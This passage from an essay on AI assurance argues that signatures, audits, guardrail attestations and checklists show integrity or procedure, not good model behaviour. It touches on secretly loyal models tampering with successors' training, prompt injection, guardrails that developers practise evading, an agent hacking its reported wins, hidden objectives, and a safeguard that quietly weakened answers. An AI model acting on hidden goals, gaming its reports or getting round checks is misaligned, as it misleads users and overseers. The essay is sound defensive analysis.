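The checks also keep test results usable after a system goes into service. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that after an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could prove in court that the model driving the car had been audited. The same records would also reveal if an engineer had deployed the wrong version by mistake.

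The two sources of risk aren't independent. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a scenario in which secretly loyal models do AI research and tamper with the training of their successors. Evidence about today's model is therefore also evidence about how likely the next one is to be tampered with.

### Five inferences and their repairs

People are wrong to treat proof that a system is intact, or that somebody followed a procedure, as proof that the system will behave well. A reader can repair such an argument by finding evidence for the missing premise or by claiming less.

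| What someone has shown | Tempting conclusion | Missing premise | Repaired claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| These are the publisher's files, unaltered | The model is trustworthy | The publisher releases only models that behave well in this use | "These are the publisher's files, and its tests for this use found the following." |
| The model got a certain score | The model complies with the law | The law requires that score on that test and nothing more | "The model gave toxic answers to 2.4% of the test prompts, and the rule allows 3%." |
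| The company followed its own rules | The product is safe | The rules are strict enough to make it safe | "The company ran the tests it promised, and they found the following." |
| The model needs its owner's permission to work | The model is loyal or ethical | The owner permits only harmless requests, and the model answers them honestly | "The owner can refuse requests, and it refuses these kinds." |
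| The agent will keep its goal | The agent is safe | The goal is the right one | "The agent will keep its goal, and this is the evidence about that goal." |

### What NVIDIA means by "trusted"

In July 2025, NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explained how the company signs the models it publishes. Most of the article claims only that customers can check where a model came from and whether anyone has altered it. But its description of one diagram says "If verification succeeds, the model is trusted", and the article ends by telling customers that signing helps them "have confidence in every model they deploy".

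Security engineers often call something trusted when they have set up a system to accept it. In that sense, the description of the diagram is correct, because the customer's software accepts the files. NVIDIA's instructions for customers, *Model Signature Verification*, also keep to the narrow claim. NVIDIA therefore doesn't argue that a signed model must behave well, but a buyer who saw only the diagram might think so.

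The article includes a picture of a "Signed" badge on a copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. NVIDIA's signature can show that NVIDIA published that copy, but confidence in how the model behaves would have to come from testing the model.

Maruseac and colleagues also define signing narrowly, then write that their standard lets organisations verify "the integrity, provenance, and trustworthiness" of models. A signature supports the first two, but it supports "trustworthiness" only if the word means no more than integrity and provenance. HiddenLayer, the security company where Wickens works, is more careful and recommends scanning signed models for malicious code, because a valid certificate helped the SolarWinds malware go undetected for months.

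The coalition CoSAI writes that if a signature is valid, "consumers can believe the information contained in the attestation". This is more cautious in context, because consumers are supposed to decide beforehand whether they trust the signer. If a signed statement turns out to be false, they can trust that signer less in future. But somebody has to discover that it was false, which could take a long time if the statement is that a model has no hidden goals.

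There is good evidence that people read too much into such signals. Browsers long displayed a padlock beside a web address to show that the connection was secure, but a fraudulent site can also have a secure connection. In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark surveyed 1,880 American users of Chrome. Just 11% thought the padlock meant only that the connection was secure, while 51% thought it meant that entering data on the site was safe.

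The participants also judged a picture of an unfamiliar online shop. Among those who mentioned the padlock, 88% of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it. A government buyer may be more careful than a survey participant, but a "Signed" badge is easy to misunderstand in the same way.

### Genuine scores, working guardrails and completed checklists

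In the abstract of *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl and colleagues say that users can "verify interaction with a compliant AI model". Their certificate proves that a particular model got a particular score, even if that score is terrible. But the auditor and the regulator agree on the test beforehand, so "compliant" may mean that the model reached the score the regulator required. In that case the claim holds, as long as the law doesn't require anything that the test leaves out.

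Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a similar system for guardrails, programs that check what an AI agent receives, does or answers. The system uses remote attestation to show that the guardrail ran before the answer went out. They simulated 210 attempts to cheat by changing the guardrail's code, the signed report or the answer, and the attestation check caught all of them.

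The guardrail itself did much worse. Llama Guard 3, one of the two that Jin and colleagues tried, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. The guardrail's code must also be public so that users can check the report, which lets a dishonest developer practise getting past it. Jin and colleagues warn that nobody should interpret or advertise their proof as proof of safety.

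Completing a procedure can give the same false comfort. *Securely Deploy AI Models with NVIDIA NIM*, another article from NVIDIA, lists eight steps for customers, such as checking signatures, reviewing software components and installing updates, but none of them tests what a model does. It then says that organisations that follow the guidelines can "confidently deploy and manage" AI systems.

That is reasonable for an article about software security, and NVIDIA discusses model behaviour in a separate passage on guardrails. But a board member who sees eight completed steps could easily take them as evidence that the model's answers are safe. A clean compliance audit under Illinois's SB 315 could mislead in the same way, because the auditor mostly checks whether the developer kept its own promises.

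### Permits the owner can't read, and goals worth keeping

Cheng and colleagues write that a "loyal" model, which works properly only with its owner's permission, ensures "compliance with safety and ethical constraints". The claim is true if the constraints are the owner's and the owner applies them to every request.

But the owner may be unable to apply them. In the basic design, the user sends the owner a transformed version of the request. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a cryptographic commitment, which normally fixes the request without revealing it. A hospital could then use the model without showing the owner patients' records. The owner would also be approving requests it couldn't read, so it could limit who used the model and how often, but not what they asked. To refuse harmful requests, the owner would have to see them or rely on someone else who had, and the hospital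 would lose some privacy.

"Harmless" also has a narrow sense in the theory of goal preservation. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) imagine a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug that would let it change its own goal so that every outcome counted as perfect. They prove that an ideal agent won't do this if it foresees the effects and judges them by its current goal, since a future self satisfied with any outcome would win fewer games.

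Everitt and colleagues call the ability to self-modify "harmless" for such an agent, meaning that it doesn't harm the original goal. They don't claim that the goal is good. They add that their result wouldn't stop the agent from hacking the chess program to report wins it hadn't earned. They also conclude that the protection is "of little consolation if the original utility function is bad", where the utility function is the agent's goal written as mathematics.

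Even keeping the original goal depends on the agent always making optimal decisions. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) concludes that an agent that sometimes makes suboptimal decisions can drift from that goal exponentially fast as it modifies itself.

### When good training seems to make integrity checks unnecessary

The reverse mistake is to skip integrity checks because there is strong evidence about a model's values. The missing premise is that the well-trained model is the one now running. In the example with a 0.1% risk from an intact model, a developer who skipped the checks would be ignoring nine-tenths of the remaining risk, the 0.9% that even flawless training couldn't remove.

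A well-trained model might resist some kinds of tampering, such as an instruction like the one someone added to Grok's prompt in May 2025. But no one can rely on it to resist a change to its weights, because the change may remove whatever would have made it resist. Good training also didn't stop Anthropic from adding a safeguard to Claude Fable 5 that weakened some answers without notifying users.

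Good values may make a model a more attractive target for tampering. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* notes that the payoff from controlling AI systems grows as they become more capable and gain autonomy. Organisations will probably give the most autonomy to the models they consider best behaved. Suppose better training cuts the risk from an intact model from 5% to 0.1%, but the model's new responsibilities raise the chance of tampering from 1% to 5%. The total risk would fall only from 5.9% to 4.6%.

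### Can alignment govern a model?

*Aligning the model was never going to govern it*, a 2026 article in The Next Web, argues that organisations need a layer of control outside the model, however well aligned it is. One of its reasons is that even a perfectly aligned model can't give an auditor a record of who used it, on what data and under whose policy, because those are facts about how an organisation deployed it. The article is right about this, and better training wouldn't supply the missing record.

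The article also applies Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor to AI models. A model isn't tamperproof, because a document it reads may contain text that overrides its instructions, an attack called prompt injection. It can't reliably act as a gate, because it may mistake data for instructions. It also has far too many weights for anyone to verify. The article therefore proposes that a small program outside the model check each action against the organisation's policy and the agent's permissions, then log the decision.

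*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) supports the central point. Training makes unsafe actions less likely, but it can't guarantee that an agent will never take one. A small program can enforce some limits, such as the payment limits in the invoice example, without fail if it works and the agent can't bypass it.

The Next Web treats that proviso as settled. According to the article, the outer layer is always invoked because nothing reaches a real resource without passing through it. That is the designers' goal, and they still have to show they achieved it. A forgotten password could give the agent another route, and an administrator could change the policy, so the outer program needs integrity checks of its own.

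The policy can also enforce only what someone has managed to write down. Suppose an agent at a benefits office may email claimants and sends one of them false advice that leads her to abandon a valid claim. The recipient, the account and the data are all permitted, so the program sends the email and logs it accurately. Whether the agent writes such emails depends on its training and goals.

Regulators, auditors, and security teams ask about a model's behaviour too, so the article goes too far when it contrasts behaviour with the question they "are actually asking". The FRONTIER Act, for example, would have outside organisations judge whether models pose too much catastrophic risk.

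The title of The Next Web's article is justified mainly because the article defines governance as control over who uses which model, on what data and under whose policy, with a record to prove it. The article doesn't claim that this control supplies good values. It acknowledges that alignment is necessary and that the outer layer doesn't make the model safe, so it avoids both mistakes discussed here.

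The two kinds of protection work best together. If a model attempts a harmful action in one task in 1,000 and the outer program blocks 90% of these attempts, one task in 10,000 ends in harm. If better training makes the attempts ten times rarer and the program still blocks 90% of them, the rate of harm falls to one task in 100,000.

### Judging a supplier's claim

Someone who receives a safety claim can test it in five steps:

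1. Rewrite the conclusion as a statement about what the system will do, for whom and in which use.
2. Beside each piece of evidence, write only what it showed, and about which system.
3. Look for words that change meaning between the evidence and the conclusion, such as "trusted", "verified", "compliant" or "loyal".
4. Write down the premises that would connect the evidence to the conclusion, including the premise that the tested system is the one in use. Ask what supports each of them.
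5. Where a premise has no support, get the evidence or narrow the conclusion.

Suppose a supplier offers a benefits office an assistant that recommends whether to approve claims. The supplier's bid reads: "Our cryptographically verified model has passed an independent safety audit, and we fully comply with our published safety framework. Your caseworkers can trust its recommendations."

Rewritten, the conclusion is that the assistant will recommend the right decision on this office's claims, with few enough errors and no hidden bias.

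| Words in the bid | What they may show | What the office should ask |
|---|---|---|
| "cryptographically verified" | The supplier signed these weights | Does the check cover the prompt, filters and software? Did the auditor test the same weights? |
| "passed an independent safety audit" | The model met some standard on some date | What were the tests and the pass mark? Did any test involve benefit claims? |
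| "fully comply with our published safety framework" | The supplier kept its own promises | What did it promise, and what did the promised tests find? |
| "can trust its recommendations" | Nothing, because this is the conclusion | How often is the assistant wrong, and about whose claims? |

Suppose the supplier replies that the signature covers only the weights, that the auditor tested those weights in March for toxic language and dangerous advice, and that the framework promises one such audit a year. Everything in the bid except its last sentence could then be true. But the argument also depends on the premise that a model which avoids toxic language and dangerous advice will judge benefit claims correctly, and the supplier has offered no evidence for this.

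The office could collect some evidence by running the complete assistant on past claims whose correct outcome it knows. If the assistant made no mistakes on 600 randomly chosen claims, the office could be 95% confident that the error rate on similar claims was below about 0.5%. It would then have to keep the tested prompt and software unchanged, or repeat the test after a change. It should also compare the assistant's decisions on claims that differ only in, say, the claimant's nationality, because a low average error rate could hide unfair treatment of a small group.

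Past claims might still not reveal a hidden goal that rarely affects a decision. Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes hidden objectives as an especially serious concern in government. The concern has some basis in practice, since *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a released frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The office therefore has good reason to leave the final decisions to caseworkers who examine each claim themselves.

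Before any of that testing is done, the supplier's evidence supports only the claim that an independent auditor tested these weights in March for toxic language and dangerous advice, and that they passed. Nobody has tested the assistant on benefit claims.
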